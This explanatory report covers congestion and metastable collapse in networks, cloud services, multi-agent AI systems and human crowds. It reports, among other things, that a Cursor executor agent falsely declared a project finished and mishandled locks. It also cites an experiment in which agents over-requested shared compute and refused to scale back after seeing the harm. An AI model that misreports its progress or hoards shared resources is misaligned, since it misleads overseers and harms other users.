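In October 1986, the data rate between Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California, Berkeley, 400 yards away, fell from 32,000 bits per second to 40. Van Jacobson describes this in *Congestion Avoidance and Control* (1988) as the first of a series of collapses on the internet.

In *Congestion Control in IP/TCP Internetworks*, Nagle (1984) describes how computers can make a congested network worse by resending data. Computers on the internet send data in small packets and resend any packet that the receiver doesn't acknowledge in time. Under heavy load, packets take longer to arrive. If the delay grows faster than the senders adjust their timers, they send second copies of packets that are still on their way. The copies add to the load and lengthen the delay, until the switching machines run out of memory and drop packets, which the senders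 then have to send again.

Nagle found that this state is stable. When Ford's engineers deliberately pushed their own network into it, the network stayed there, sending every packet several times and delivering a small fraction of its normal output. More memory would have made things worse, because packets would have waited longer before the network dropped any, and an even larger share of them would have been duplicates. A very long queue causes the same problem on a server.

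Jacobson recorded a single connection starting up that used only 35% of its available bandwidth for new data. The rest went to repeats, and some data was sent five times. In the formula above, that makes w about 1.9, which would cut output by two-thirds, far less than the 800-fold drop to 40 bits per second. That drop happened on one path on a bad day, so it doesn't show how much the internet as a whole lost.

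The waste also began well before the network was full. Jacobson calculated that the timer rule in the original standard worked only at loads of up to 30%. Above that, computers would start resending packets that were merely late. The Arpanet, the network from which the internet grew, was running at 75% of capacity during one later collapse.

Better timers and more cautious sending largely cured this kind of collapse. But a network can also waste capacity by carrying packets that are dropped before they arrive. *Congestion Control Principles* (Floyd, 2000) describes a simulation in which three senders that slowed down under congestion shared a link with a fourth that never did. The fourth sender's packets also had to cross a second link with 9% of the shared link's capacity. As it sent faster, more of its packets crossed the shared link and were then dropped at the second. The shared link's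 total goodput was 99% when the fourth sender sent at under 1% of the link's capacity, and 11% when it sent at 131%. None of the fourth sender's packets were resent, and its own goodput stopped growing at 8.4%.

This second kind of waste may matter more for agents because their jobs take many steps, and a job that fails at its last step wastes much more than one that a server rejects at the start. Like the fourth sender's packets, the three coding agents that failed in April 2026 used the shared resource before they failed.

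### A retry storm, step by step

*Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) argues that metastable failures can look different but share one pattern, in which a shock starts a loop that then keeps itself going. The best-known example is a retry storm, in which failures cause retries and the retries cause more failures.

Suppose a server can answer 100 requests a second and receives 80 new ones each second. Clients wait one second for a reply and try each request up to four times. The server processes requests in order of arrival and cannot detect when a client has given up.

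Now the server stalls for ten seconds. In the first second, 80 requests arrive. In the next, 80 new requests and 80 repeats arrive, then 240 requests in the third second and 4 × 80 = 320 in each second after that. When the server recovers, about 2,700 requests are waiting. It needs 27 seconds to get through them, and nearly all the clients who sent them have given up. Requests that arrive in the meantime join the back of the queue and expire there too. New requests have stayed at 80 a second throughout, well within capacity, but repeats keep total demand at 320. The queue therefore grows by 220 a second, and the server runs at full capacity without answering anyone in time.

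A shorter stall can have the same effect. After a one-second stall, the backlog is 80 requests, and the server answers each one just before its client gives up. After a two-second stall, the backlog is 240 requests, no client gets a reply in time, and the system never recovers.

Suppose instead that clients limit their retries to 10% of new demand, which makes total demand 88 a second. The ten-second stall leaves a backlog of about 880, which the server reduces by 12 a second and clears in about 73 seconds. For about the first 65 seconds, the line is still too long for any client to get an answer within a second. With no retries, the backlog would be 800 and would clear in 40 seconds.

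Retries do the damage only in combination with stale work. Suppose the server could refuse any request it can't answer within a second, and that refusing was instant and took no work. All its effort would then go to clients who are still waiting. It would answer 100 of them a second while only 80 new requests arrived, so it would recover even with four tries per request. Refusing a request does take some work in practice, but the server in this example would keep up as long as that was less than about a twelfth of the work of answering it.

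According to *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022), a system with a loop that multiplies demand is safe if its normal load stays below its capacity divided by the largest possible multiplication. For the server above, that threshold is 100/4 = 25 requests a second. Below 25, the server recovers from any temporary shock. Between 25 and 100, it works normally until a large enough shock hits. Companies run systems in this vulnerable range on purpose, because keeping three-quarters of every machine idle is expensive.

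### Tests and real outages

Huang and colleagues reproduced a retry storm with a real database, MongoDB, running on three servers. Clients sent about 6,200 requests a second and waited three seconds for a reply before retrying, up to four times. The researchers briefly took away most of the main server's computing power, then restored it and observed what happened.

| Computing power removed | Duration | Requests per second | Result |
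|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 10 seconds | 6,200 | Recovered |
| 80% | 10 seconds | 6,200 | Stayed down |
| 80% | 9 seconds | 6,200 | Recovered |
| 80% | 10 seconds | 4,200 | Recovered |

In the run that stayed down, clients were eventually making about 20,000 attempts a second, and goodput fell by about 90%, to 600 a second. It was still down when the experiment ended several minutes later. The threshold between nine and ten seconds is specific to this setup, but we would expect a sharp threshold from the arithmetic above. That sharpness also makes testing hard, because a team that tried a nine-second slowdown would have concluded that its database was fine.

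The same researchers went through hundreds of public incident reports and found 21 outages that fitted the pattern, though some were only plausible matches. Retries kept more than half of them going. Most of the outages with a known length lasted hours, and the longest lasted three days. Companies rarely publish reports on small failures, so the sample overrepresents large failures and can't show how common the pattern is overall. But experienced operators do keep running into it, and at least 4 of Amazon Web Services' 15 major outages over a decade were of this type. One outage, in a database cluster running at only 10% to 30% of capacity, ended on its own once the trigger was gone.

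The same loop can occur without retries, as it did at Twitter. During a load test on a busy day, requests piled up in the memory of a core service. The software then spent more time on garbage collection (clearing memory that programs no longer need) and less on requests, so more of them piled up. Engineers reduced the load in three steps, at one point to more than 20% below a level the service had handled well earlier, but the success rate kept falling. It recovered only after they restarted the service. Each request took more work when the queue was long, which makes this the closest of these examples to friction that grows with pressure.

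Predicting such failures is still difficult. Bronson and colleagues called protection against unknown ones an open problem. Two later papers offer ways to estimate when a given service is vulnerable. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines queueing models with simulators, and *Modeling Metastability* (Haeberlen, 2025) proposes a simple model. Both approaches depend on someone having included the right feedback loop in the model. The next case involved a loop that its operator had no procedure for.

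### The AWS outage of October 2025

On October 19, 2025, a fault at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, made DynamoDB, one of its main databases, unreachable in the Northern Virginia region. Two automated programs had tried to update the database's address record at nearly the same time, which left the record empty. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, the outage began at 11:48 PM Pacific time, and engineers had restored the record by 2:25 AM. An ordinary overload would have begun to clear then.

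Meanwhile, EC2, which rents out virtual machines, had been losing the leases that its management system holds on physical servers. The system has to renew each lease every few minutes, and the renewals depend on DynamoDB. Virtual machines that were already running weren't affected, but EC2 could no longer start new ones on servers whose leases had expired.

When the database came back, the management system tried to renew all the missing leases. There were so many that attempts timed out before they could finish, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue. AWS says the system had entered "congestive collapse" and could not make progress. After trying several fixes, engineers restricted incoming work at 4:14 AM and began to restart some of the management machines, which emptied their queues. By 5:28 AM every server had a lease again.

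The management system stayed stuck for almost two hours after the original fault was gone, then recovered in about an hour and a quarter once engineers had discarded the queued work. That sequence is strong evidence of a metastable failure, but AWS doesn't publish the queue lengths or the number of servers, so outsiders can't check how much of the work was repeats. The load that kept the system down came from its own attempt to repair itself, not from greedy customers. Each machine was right to attempt the repair, but they all did so at once.

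The trouble then spread to other services. A backlog of network settings for new virtual machines took until 10:36 AM to clear. Meanwhile, automated health checks were testing new machines that hadn't yet received their settings. The results alternated between failed and healthy, so the system kept removing machines from service and putting them back. This overloaded the health checks themselves, and the delays led the system to take working capacity out of use. Engineers stopped these removals at 9:36 AM by switching off the automatic process. EC2 was fully back to normal at 1:50 PM, more than eleven hours after engineers had repaired the address record.

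AWS plans to limit incoming work based on queue length and to test the lease system's recovery at scale. Both measures make sense if wasted work was the cause. Adding machines alone might not have fixed the problem, because in this design every additional server needs a lease too.

### Systems that only queue

Many shared systems have none of this waste. *Getting in the Zone for Successful Scalability* (Holtman and Gunther, 2008) sorts workloads by the two terms of the scalability law, contention and coordination overhead. Searches through separate pieces of text and queries that only read data have neither, so more workers mean more output. Tasks that must take turns have contention but no coordination overhead, and their output levels off. Output falls only in systems that have to keep several copies of something consistent.

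The sorting is a rough guide at best. It puts tasks that need a lock in the group whose throughput levels off, but memcached's throughput fell because of a lock. Handing a lock from one thread to another takes work, and that work can grow when many threads compete for the lock.

For agents, a better test is what happens to a request that has to wait. Load will delay requests without reducing the server's output if each request takes the same amount of work however long the line is, and if somebody still wants the answer when it comes. Nagle made the same point about networks, saying that congestion stays under control as long as only one copy of each packet is in transit. The local model servers on which all ten of Agyemang and colleagues' agents finished seem to meet these conditions. So would a batch of agents that runs overnight, each sending one request at a time and waiting as long as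 it takes.

Waste does little harm while a system has spare capacity. A client that sends every request twice to a server running at 20% of capacity costs money, but it doesn't slow anyone down much. But a system can leave this safe group without anyone changing the server. If the owner of the overnight agents gives each request a 30-second timeout and three retries, the same machine with the same number of agents can fill up with requests that nobody is waiting for.

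## Agents sharing locks, caches and code platforms

Most of what engineers know about wasted work comes from networks and databases older than today's AI agents. The measurements on agents themselves are nearly all from 2026 and come from a few companies and research groups. In one system, agents delayed one another. In another, they reduced how much the whole group got done. A third, a platform under heavy agent traffic, was slow to recover from overload.

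### Twenty agents and one lock

Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, tested whether a large group of agents could work on one program, mainly by having them build a web browser from scratch. In its first design for a team, all the agents had the same role and coordinated through a shared file that listed who was doing what. Each agent read the file, claimed a task and updated its entry. A lock let only one agent at a time change the file, so that two agents couldn't claim the same task.

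Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three. Lin's later *Towards self-driving codebases* puts the figure at one to three. In both accounts, the agents spent most of their time waiting.

Some of that waiting would have happened with any lock, but the agents also used this one badly. They held it too long or sometimes didn't release it. Some failed while holding it, some tried to take a lock they already had, and some changed the file without taking the lock. More prompting didn't help. Cursor also gave the agents a tool for waiting until another agent had finished something, but they rarely used it.

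An unreleased lock is a separate problem from a long queue, because it stops all work on the file until something resets it, even with only two agents. Ordinary software often guards against this with locks that expire automatically, like the leases in the AWS outage. Lin doesn't mention trying that in either post, so part of the slowdown may have come from a fragile lock rather than the number of agents.

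Cursor then replaced the lock with optimistic concurrency control, in which agents can read the file at any time, but a change fails if someone else has changed the file since the agent last read it. This was simpler and more robust, but the project still didn't move forward, because the agents made small, safe changes and none took responsibility for the hard parts. Congestion wasn't the cause, so faster access to the file wouldn't have fixed the problem.

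### How much was lost to the lock

Amdahl's law gives a rough estimate of σ, the share of the work that only one agent can do at a time. If twenty agents produce 2.5 times as much as one, σ is 7/19, or about 37%. Producing three times as much implies 30%, and twice as much implies 47%. If twenty agents really did fall to the output of one, as the bottom of Lin's later range would mean, they did none of the work in parallel.

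It's tempting to conclude that Cursor would have got more done with fewer agents, but the figure doesn't show that. Two quite different curves pass through the same point:

| Agents | Output if agents only wait their turn (σ = 0.37) | Output if coordination overhead also grows (σ = 0.05, κ = 0.016) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| 8 | 2.2 | 3.6 |
| 20 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 40 | 2.6 | 1.4 |

On the first curve, the extra agents waste money but do no harm. On the second, eight agents would have produced over 40% more than twenty. Lin doesn't give the output of four or eight agents on the same project, or explain how Cursor measured the output of twenty. The experiment therefore shows delay, but it is unknown whether output was also lost.

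### Planners, workers and the integrator

Cursor next gave agents different roles. A planner wrote a plan, an executor was responsible for carrying it out and handed tasks to workers, and a judge decided whether another round was necessary. This solved many of the coordination problems, but each round had to wait for its slowest worker. Cursor then let the executor do the planning as well, so it could hand out new tasks at any time. The executor now had too many jobs. It paused at random, did workers' tasks itself, refused to hand out more than a few narrow tasks and said the project was finished when it wasn't.

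In the final design, a root planner is responsible for the whole project and writes no code. It can hand parts to subplanners, which can divide their parts further. A worker takes one task, works on its own copy of the code and doesn't communicate with other workers. When it finishes, it sends one report to the planner that asked for the work.

Arranging agents in a tree removes most of the connections through which they can delay each other. Twenty agents have 190 links if they all coordinate with each other, but only 19 in a tree. For 300 agents, the numbers are 44,850 and 299. The tree should keep κ in the scalability law small, provided that workers rarely touch the same code.

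Workers still had to combine their changes, and Cursor briefly recreated its original problem by adding an integrator, an agent that checked all the work and resolved conflicts before merging it. Hundreds of workers then had to go through that one agent. Changing the prompts didn't fix this either, so Cursor removed the integrator and found that the workers could handle conflicts themselves. The final system peaked at about 1,000 commits an hour, while an integrator that needed a minute for each commit would have merged only 60.

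Another slowdown came from requiring the code to be completely correct before every commit. A single typo could then halt the whole system, because many agents left their own tasks to fix it and got in each other's way. This is the closest thing in Cursor's account to a jam at a door, since the agents' combined efforts to remove the obstacle made it worse. The slowdown probably counts as lost output, but Lin gives no numbers for it. Cursor solved the problem by tolerating a small rate of errors and fixing them in a separate pass before release.

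That choice makes the figure of 1,000 commits an hour harder to interpret. Some of those commits must have repaired earlier ones, so goodput was lower than throughput by an unknown amount. Lin also says that the number of tokens the agents process scales linearly in the final design, but token count is closer to a measure of effort than of results.

Each run took place on one large computer. Once Cursor had capped the agents' memory use, the disk became the bottleneck because hundreds of agents were compiling the browser at the same time. A later run, with the browser split into many self-contained packages, spent much less time waiting for compilation and was several times faster. Common programming tools such as Git also use shared locks, which hardly matter to one person but can delay hundreds of agents on one machine. A company could avoid much of this delay by giving each agent its own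 computer.

### When the cache is too small for everyone

A language model writes one token at a time, and for each new token it uses numbers called keys and values, computed from all the earlier tokens. The server stores these in a KV cache in the memory of its GPUs, the chips that run the model, so that it doesn't have to recompute them for every token. An agent takes up more of the cache as it works, because everything it writes and every tool result adds tokens.

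When an agent pauses to use a tool, for example to run tests, its part of the cache sits idle. A server that is short of memory usually deletes whatever has gone unused the longest. If that includes the agent's cache, the server has to process the agent's whole history again after the tests finish before the model can continue. The rebuilt cache takes up memory, which can make the server delete the cache of another agent that is waiting for a tool.

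A simplified case shows how suddenly this can happen. Suppose the memory has room for 32 histories of equal length, and 32 agents take turns in a fixed order. Every agent finds its cache intact. If a 33rd agent joins, the server has to delete a history each time it needs space. It picks the one that has gone unused longest, which belongs to the agent whose turn is next, so all 33 agents find their cache gone every time. Real agents take turns less regularly and their histories differ in length, so we expect a less extreme drop in cache hits.

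Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *CONCUR*, measured the drop with DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, on 16 GPUs. They timed how long batches of agents took to finish, with and without a controller that limits how many agents run at once. Dividing the number of agents by the time gives the output per hour:

| Agents in the batch | Time without controller | Finished per hour | Time with controller | Finished per hour |
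|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 873 s | 66 | 521 s | 111 |
| 32 | 1,226 s | 94 | 1,018 s | 113 |
| 40 | 3,877 s | 37 | 2,043 s | 70 |

Without the controller, going from 32 agents to 40 more than tripled the time to finish and cut output per hour by 60%. This is the clearest case measured with agents of lost output in the strict sense. Someone with 40 jobs would have finished sooner by running 32 first and the other eight afterwards. Even if those eight took as long as a batch of 16, the total would be about 2,100 seconds, nearly as fast as with the controller.

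The cache figures fit this explanation. In a test with the same three batch sizes on eight GPUs, the hit rate, or the share of needed text still in the cache, fell from 80% to 78% and then to 35%. In one run that Chen and colleagues followed over time, the cache worked well at first, while the histories were short. But for more than 90% of the run, the memory was nearly full and the hit rate was low, and rebuilding deleted caches took 49.1% of the total time. The hit rate partly recovered near the end, as agents finished and freed their memory.

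The system lost output while it was overloaded but recovered when the load fell, so it wasn't stuck like the retrying clients' server. The load might not fall on a public service where new agents keep arriving.

These results also qualify what the earlier test with ten agents on local model servers seemed to show. Such a server behaves like a simple queue only while the agents' histories fit in its memory. With much longer tasks, the same ten agents could start to create extra work for each other.

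### Two ways to keep the cache from thrashing

Chen and colleagues' controller, CONCUR, is based on how computers on the internet slow down when the network is congested. It tracks how full the cache is and how often the cache still holds the text that agents need (the hit rate). When less than 20% of the cache is in use, CONCUR lets in two more agents. When more than 50% is in use and the hit rate is below 20%, it halves the number of agents. Otherwise it leaves the number unchanged. It pauses agents only between steps, so it never interrupts a reply.

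Limiting agents worked much better than limiting requests. In a test with 256 agents using Qwen3-32B, a smaller model, on eight GPUs, the batch took 1,480 seconds with no control and 2,049 seconds with a fixed cap on the number of requests. The cap made agents wait regardless of how much data they had in the cache, and the server had often deleted that data by the time they got their turn. Moving cached data to the computer's ordinary memory instead of deleting it brought the time down to 976 seconds. CONCUR, which limits agents, took 362 seconds, 4.09 times as fast as no control.

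That was the best of six settings, and in the other five the gain was between 1.2 and 3 times. The controller is also sensitive to its thresholds. When the researchers lowered the threshold for admitting more agents from 20% cache use to 10%, the batch that had taken 362 seconds took 2,894, almost twice as long as with no controller. Raising the threshold to 50% was nearly as bad. The lower threshold presumably left the GPUs short of work, and the higher one let in too many agents. Even with good thresholds, 40 DeepSeek agents finished fewer jobs per hour than 32, so the controller reduced the drop in output but did not eliminate it.

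Kang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ThunderAgent*, found the same problem with different models and server software. Deleted caches made the average request take up to 7.14 times as long as it did without thrashing. A longer delay doesn't necessarily mean lower total output. If each agent has one request running at a time, output is the number of agents divided by the time per step, so twice as many agents at twice the latency would produce as much as before. But Kang and colleagues also measured throughput, which collapsed in the existing systems once the agents needed more memory than the GPUs had. With their own scheduler, throughput stayed roughly level as they added agents, much as it would in a simple queue.

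The ThunderAgent scheduler pauses agents when memory runs short, starting with those waiting for a tool. Among these, it first pauses the ones with the shortest histories, because the computation needed to rebuild a cache grows with the square of its length. Pausing two agents with 10,000 tokens each frees as much memory as pausing one with 20,000, but rebuilding the two caches takes half as much computation. The scheduler also gives less weight to an agent's cache the longer its tool takes, because holding an idle cache wastes memory. ThunderAgent processed between 1.48 and 3.58 times as many steps per minute as vLLM, a widely used server program.

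Kang and colleagues noticed two further problems that the size of the cache doesn't explain. First, when agents ran on two machines, the usual rule was to send each agent back to the machine that already had its cache, so one machine could fill up while the other still had room. At one point their memory use differed by 51%. Second, each coding agent needs its own test environment, and when the software didn't delete the environments of agents that had finished, those environments piled up until the disk was full. This would eventually stop even a small group of agents, as would the lock that nobody released.

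Both teams were testing their own remedies, so the size of the gains may be overstated. The drop in output is better supported, because two groups found it independently and the mechanism predicts it.

### Five agents that ask for too much

The agents in these tests didn't choose how much memory to take. In an experiment by Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, they did choose. Five agents, which produced images, text, video, code and speech, shared a server with 20 units of computing power. In each round, every agent asked for between 2 and 8 units. If the requests added up to 20 or less, everyone got what they had asked for. Otherwise the server cut every request by the same factor:

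amount received = amount requested × (20 / total requested)²

If all five agents ask for 8 units, the total is 40, the factor is (20/40)² = 1/4, and each agent gets 2, so 10 of the 20 units go unused. If each had asked for 4, each would have received 4.

An agent that wants as much as possible still has a reason to ask for 8:

| The agent asks for | Each of the other four asks for | The agent gets | Each of the others gets |
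|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 | 4 | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 8 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 2 | 2 |

Asking for 8 brings in more than asking for 4, or any other amount, whatever the others request. This has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma and resembles the case of the ten ALOHA stations, which each gained by sending more often.

The researchers tried three prompts. One told agents to put the quality of their own work first and avoiding cuts second, one reversed the order, and one gave both goals without ranking them. The second and third prompts led to less over-asking than the first, but none eliminated it. Some agents refused to ask for less even though they saw a report on the allocations and cuts after each round. Huang and colleagues conclude that prompts alone aren't enough and that the system may need hard limits.

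The lost output in this experiment comes from the formula. A server that divided its 20 units in proportion to the requests would give each agent 4 even if all five asked for 8, and nothing would be wasted. The experiment therefore measures whether agents ask for too much when they know that doing so hurts everyone, not how often real servers lose output. With only three repetitions of five rounds per prompt, that measurement is rough. Agents may also ask for too much for reasons other than selfishness, since even an agent that wants to stay within the limit has to guess what the other four will ask for.

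Under the formula, requests that exceed capacity by 25% reduce the group's output by 20%, a smaller loss than on the DeepSeek server, where 25% more agents reduced output by 60%.

### How fast GitHub's load has grown

GitHub is the largest shared system with public records of how it handles agents. Developers pushed 986 million commits to it in 2025, or about 82 million a month, according to GitHub's *What 986 million code pushes say about the developer workflow in 2025*. They also merged an average of 43.2 million pull requests (proposed changes to a project) a month, according to It's FOSS's *GitHub's 2025 Report Reveals Some Surprising Developer Trends* (2025).

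By April 2026, GitHub had 1.4 billion commits, presumably per month, and 90 million merged pull requests per month, according to a post by its chief technology officer that Basil Brightmoor (2026) summarises on a personal blog. Claw Times (2026) quotes GitHub's chief operating officer giving a figure in the same range, 275 million commits a week.

If the counts are comparable, commits grew about 17-fold while merged pull requests only doubled. Agents may save their work in much smaller steps than people do, or much of what they write may never end up in a finished project. Either way, commits are a poor measure of how much more useful software people are getting, but a better measure of load, because GitHub has to store every commit and many trigger automated tests.

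GitHub attributes the growth in large part to AI-assisted and agentic development, but it's hard to say how much comes from agents acting alone. Claw Times reports, third-hand, that agents opened 17 million pull requests in March 2026, up from about 4 million in September 2025. Even if people had merged all of them, the 13 million increase would explain less than a third of the growth in merged pull requests. The count probably leaves out code that people wrote with an agent and submitted under their own names.

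The growth surprised GitHub. In October 2025 it began work on a tenfold increase in capacity, but by February 2026 it had decided to prepare for 30 times its scale at the time, according to Neowin's *GitHub pivots to 'Availability First' as AI agent surge triggers reliability crisis*. GitHub said in its report for May 2026 that it had more than doubled its effective capacity in four months. If capacity doubled every four months, a 30-fold increase would take about 20 months.

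### Which outages came from load

GitHub publishes a monthly list of incidents that made its services slower or unavailable. It counted between two and six incidents a month from October 2025 to March 2026, then ten in April, nine in May, six in June, eight in July and five in August (GitHub, 2026). *GitHub availability report* (Oleksy, 2026) lists two in September, and the latest report, which Oleksy published on November 13, lists eight in October.

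These counts don't simply follow the load. GitHub said in its August report that traffic was still growing significantly, and September then had the fewest incidents since January. A count also treats a half-hour problem with one feature the same as a ten-hour outage. The causes are more informative, and GitHub explains them in some detail. Its reports for February, May and August cover 20 incidents, which sort roughly as follows:

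| Main cause | February | May | August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand close to a limit | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Overload created by GitHub's own changes or repairs | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Defect or wrong setting, without overload | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Failure at an outside supplier | 1 | 1 | 2 |

So demand played a main part in five of the 20. Some of these are judgement calls. The May 4 incident, for instance, counts as demand because a routine change to a large database table ran for hours without trouble and overloaded the database only when traffic rose towards its weekly peak.

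Many of the defects had nothing to do with how many agents were active. On May 26, an automated system suspended the account used by GitHub Actions, the service that runs tests and other automated jobs, and no new jobs could start for over an hour and a half. On April 23, a faulty merge feature silently undid earlier changes to customers' code, and GitHub learned of it from customers three and a half hours later. Brightmoor rightly says that this wasn't a load problem. Growth can expose some defects sooner, though. On May 6, people couldn't start new comment threads on pull requests because a table had run out of 32-bit numbers to label them. Heavier use exhausted the numbers earlier, but less agent activity would only have postponed the failure.

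On February 9, GitHub overloaded itself without any rise in demand. A change to how it cached user settings made a huge number of cache entries update at once, which overwhelmed a shared component. Engineers turned off those updates, but updates from another source caused a second outage that day.

In the May 5 incident, GitHub was starting more machines for Actions in one region when its requests hit an internal rate limit. The software was supposed to slow down after a refusal, but it didn't react to the error code it received. About 13.5% of jobs that asked for a standard machine in that period failed, and about 8,500 requests for code reviews by GitHub's AI assistant, Copilot, timed out. The repair then introduced bad configuration data, and the next morning 17.1% of jobs that asked for a standard machine failed.

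### Three overloads in August

The three load incidents in August bear most directly on the question of whether more traffic makes everyone slower.

On August 6, a routine software update briefly took some machines for Actions out of service. The rest were already running close to their limits, and the extra traffic overloaded them. Engineers undid the update and confirmed that it was harmless in itself, but the incident lasted 10 hours and 42 minutes. During the recovery, a bug gave machines jobs that GitHub had already cancelled. The machines kept retrying these instead of picking up valid work, so the backlog sustained itself. Of GitHub's incidents, this one looks the most like a system that stays down after the original disruption has ended.

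On August 17, a new peak in traffic overloaded the equipment that distributes requests in one data centre. A bug made some client software retry far too often, which greatly increased traffic to a service that checks users' identities. GitHub reports "broad and immediate recovery" once engineers shut down the overloaded processes and blocked the requests triggering retries. That suggests the retries were keeping the service down. But the incident began during the working day, when ordinary demand may also have stayed high, so the recovery doesn't prove that the system would have remained stuck at a normal load.

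The third, on August 26, began when a burst of events hit a database that was already near its limit. Queries took longer and longer, and Actions jobs failed to start. Switching to a backup database helped only briefly. Engineers then had to restrict incoming work by hand, and at first they let in slightly too much. GitHub attributes the incident to shared infrastructure that hadn't kept up with the growth of Actions. The reports don't include the number of jobs completed per minute at each level of demand, so it's impossible to tell how much output was lost and how much work was only delayed.

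AI agents helped push GitHub close to its limits, where a routine update or a busy afternoon could overload it. This doesn't show that the agents behaved badly. GitHub doesn't separate their traffic from people's in these incidents, and the retries it describes came from bugs in ordinary software.

GitHub has since moved a third of Actions jobs to spare machines, which lowered the peak load on one set of cache processors from 98% to 80%. It expected this extra headroom to last about three months. It also added overload protection to Git, the system that stores the code. This let it serve 6.4% more traffic and sped up the slowest requests, which suggests that overload had also been reducing the amount of traffic Git could serve.

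## Density thresholds, crushes and what would count as a crush for agents

The computer overloads described so far led to lost time, money or output, and most of the people affected could try again later. Overcrowding in a physical crowd, however, can kill people. Whether an overloaded agent system could do comparable harm depends on what changes as a crowd gets denser and which of those changes cause deaths.

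### Where pedestrian flow peaks

The number of people who get through a corridor each second depends on how closely they walk and how fast:

flow = density × speed × width

People slow down as they get closer together, partly because they have to take shorter steps. Suppose they walk at 1.3 m/s with nobody around and lose 0.26 m/s for each person per square metre. For a corridor one metre wide:

| People per square metre | Speed (m/s) | People per second |
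|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 1.56 |
| 2.5 | 0.65 | 1.63 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 1.04 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |

The corridor lets through as many people per second at a density of four as at a density of one, but each person takes four times as long. The dense state is also unstable. If 1.2 people arrive each second and only 1.04 get out, the density rises and the flow drops further. With the same arrivals and a starting density of one, the density would settle at about 1.2. Throughput on a slotted ALOHA channel also rises and then falls as load increases, with a tipping point on the falling side.

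Real curves have this general shape, but researchers disagree about where the peak is. In *Enhanced empirical data for the fundamental diagram and the flow through bottlenecks* (2008), Seyfried, Boltes and colleagues compared planning guides and measurements for level ground. The maximum flow ranged from 1.2 to 1.8 people per metre per second. It occurred at densities from 1.75 to 7 people per square metre, and people stopped moving at densities from 3.8 to 10. The density that gives the maximum flow on one curve can therefore be high enough to stop movement on another.

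Some proposed explanations concern the walkers, such as their culture, their motivation and whether they are commuting or shopping. Culture is probably not the main one, since data from the London Underground and central Osaka agree well. Direction may matter more, since everyone walked the same way in both places. But even for two-way traffic alone, *Ordering in bidirectional pedestrian flows and its influence on the fundamental diagram* (2011) gives a range of about 1.3 to 2.3 people per square metre for the peak, and concludes that differences in method make it impossible to say how much direction matters.

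The measuring method can change the curve even when the walkers are the same. Seyfried and colleagues had between 17 and 70 soldiers walk in single file and analysed the same recorded paths in two ways. In one analysis they measured movement past a fixed point for 30 seconds, and in the other they used snapshots of a four-metre stretch. The results diverged at high densities, where people kept stopping and starting.

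Suppose the line has two people per metre, and at any moment half stand still and half walk at 0.5 m/s. The average speed in a snapshot is 0.25 m/s. An observer at a fixed point counts only the people who walk past, one every two seconds, and records a speed of 0.5 m/s. Dividing flow by speed, the observer gets a density of one person per metre, half the true figure.

### When people stop controlling their own movement

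These curves come from people who can still choose where to step. *The Dynamics of Crowd Disasters* (Helbing, Johansson and Al-Abideen, 2007) analyses video of a crowd that had lost that choice. The video shows pilgrims near the entrance to the Jamarat Bridge in Mina, Saudi Arabia, on January 12, 2006, before and during a deadly accident. Software tracked everyone in an area of 20 by 14 metres for 45 minutes, with about 95% accuracy.

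The researchers measured density around each point by counting the people nearby and giving closer ones more weight, with about 63% of the weight falling within one metre. Density measured this way exceeded ten people per square metre in places. Such peaks are typically about twice the crowd's average, so a crowd that reaches ten by this method can average five in a head count over a whole plaza.

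Once the local density passed six people per square metre, the local flow fell to a third or less of its earlier value. More people were arriving than leaving, so the crowd became denser. On most published curves the crowd would eventually have stopped, but its average speed was still above zero at ten people per square metre. Unlike cars in a jam, which stop before they touch, people at the back of a crowd can keep moving forward and compress those in front.

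The video shows two sudden changes. At 11:53 am, smooth walking gave way to stop-and-go waves that travelled backwards through the crowd. At 12:19 pm, people began to lurch in all directions, packed so tightly that they couldn't control where they moved. Helbing and colleagues call this crowd turbulence. Groups of people move as a block until the stress becomes too great and the block breaks up, much as an earthquake releases stress in rock. People in the tightest spots also push to gain space, which adds energy where the crowd can least absorb it. Some people stumbled and fell, becoming obstacles for those behind, who couldn't stop. The accident began about ten minutes after the turbulence did.

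Density alone was a poor guide to when and where turbulence would start. Helbing and colleagues propose a measure called "pressure", which multiplies density by the variance of people's velocities. Turbulence set in when it passed 0.02 per second squared. At six people per square metre, that corresponds to velocities that typically differ from the average by only about 6 cm/s. This "pressure" probably rises with the physical force on people's chests, but it doesn't measure that force. Its critical value also depends on the size of the area used to calculate density.

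### The crowd at San Fermín

Each July, more than 5,000 people pack a square about 50 metres by 20 in Pamplona, Spain, for the opening of the San Fermín festival. For *Emergence of collective oscillations in massive human crowds* (2025), Gu, Guiselin and colleagues filmed the crowd from balconies in four different years. They used a neural network to detect people's heads, and its counts were within 5% of those made by hand. They estimated movement by matching small patches of one video frame with the next.

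The average density rose steadily to nearly six people per square metre by the opening, with up to nine in places. Around half an hour beforehand, when the average reached 4.0 (give or take 0.5), hundreds of people at a time abruptly began to move together in rough circles, taking about 18 seconds per turn, with no music or signal. Such a group can weigh more than ten tonnes.

After the opening, security staff split the crowd in two, and both halves circled faster. Gu and colleagues found that the period of this motion is proportional to the available width, so going from 23 metres to 10 should shorten it from 18 seconds to about 8.

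Their explanation doesn't depend on what individuals want. The walls and the packed bodies resist displacement like a spring. People's feet tend to push in the direction the crowd is moving, which amplifies the motion, but another effect turns that push against the flow, so the crowd moves in circles. *When legs and bodies synchronize* (2026) produces circles with a period of about 12 seconds using a different model, in which people lose their balance and regain it. Because both models produce circles, we can't tell from the circles alone which mechanism is at work.

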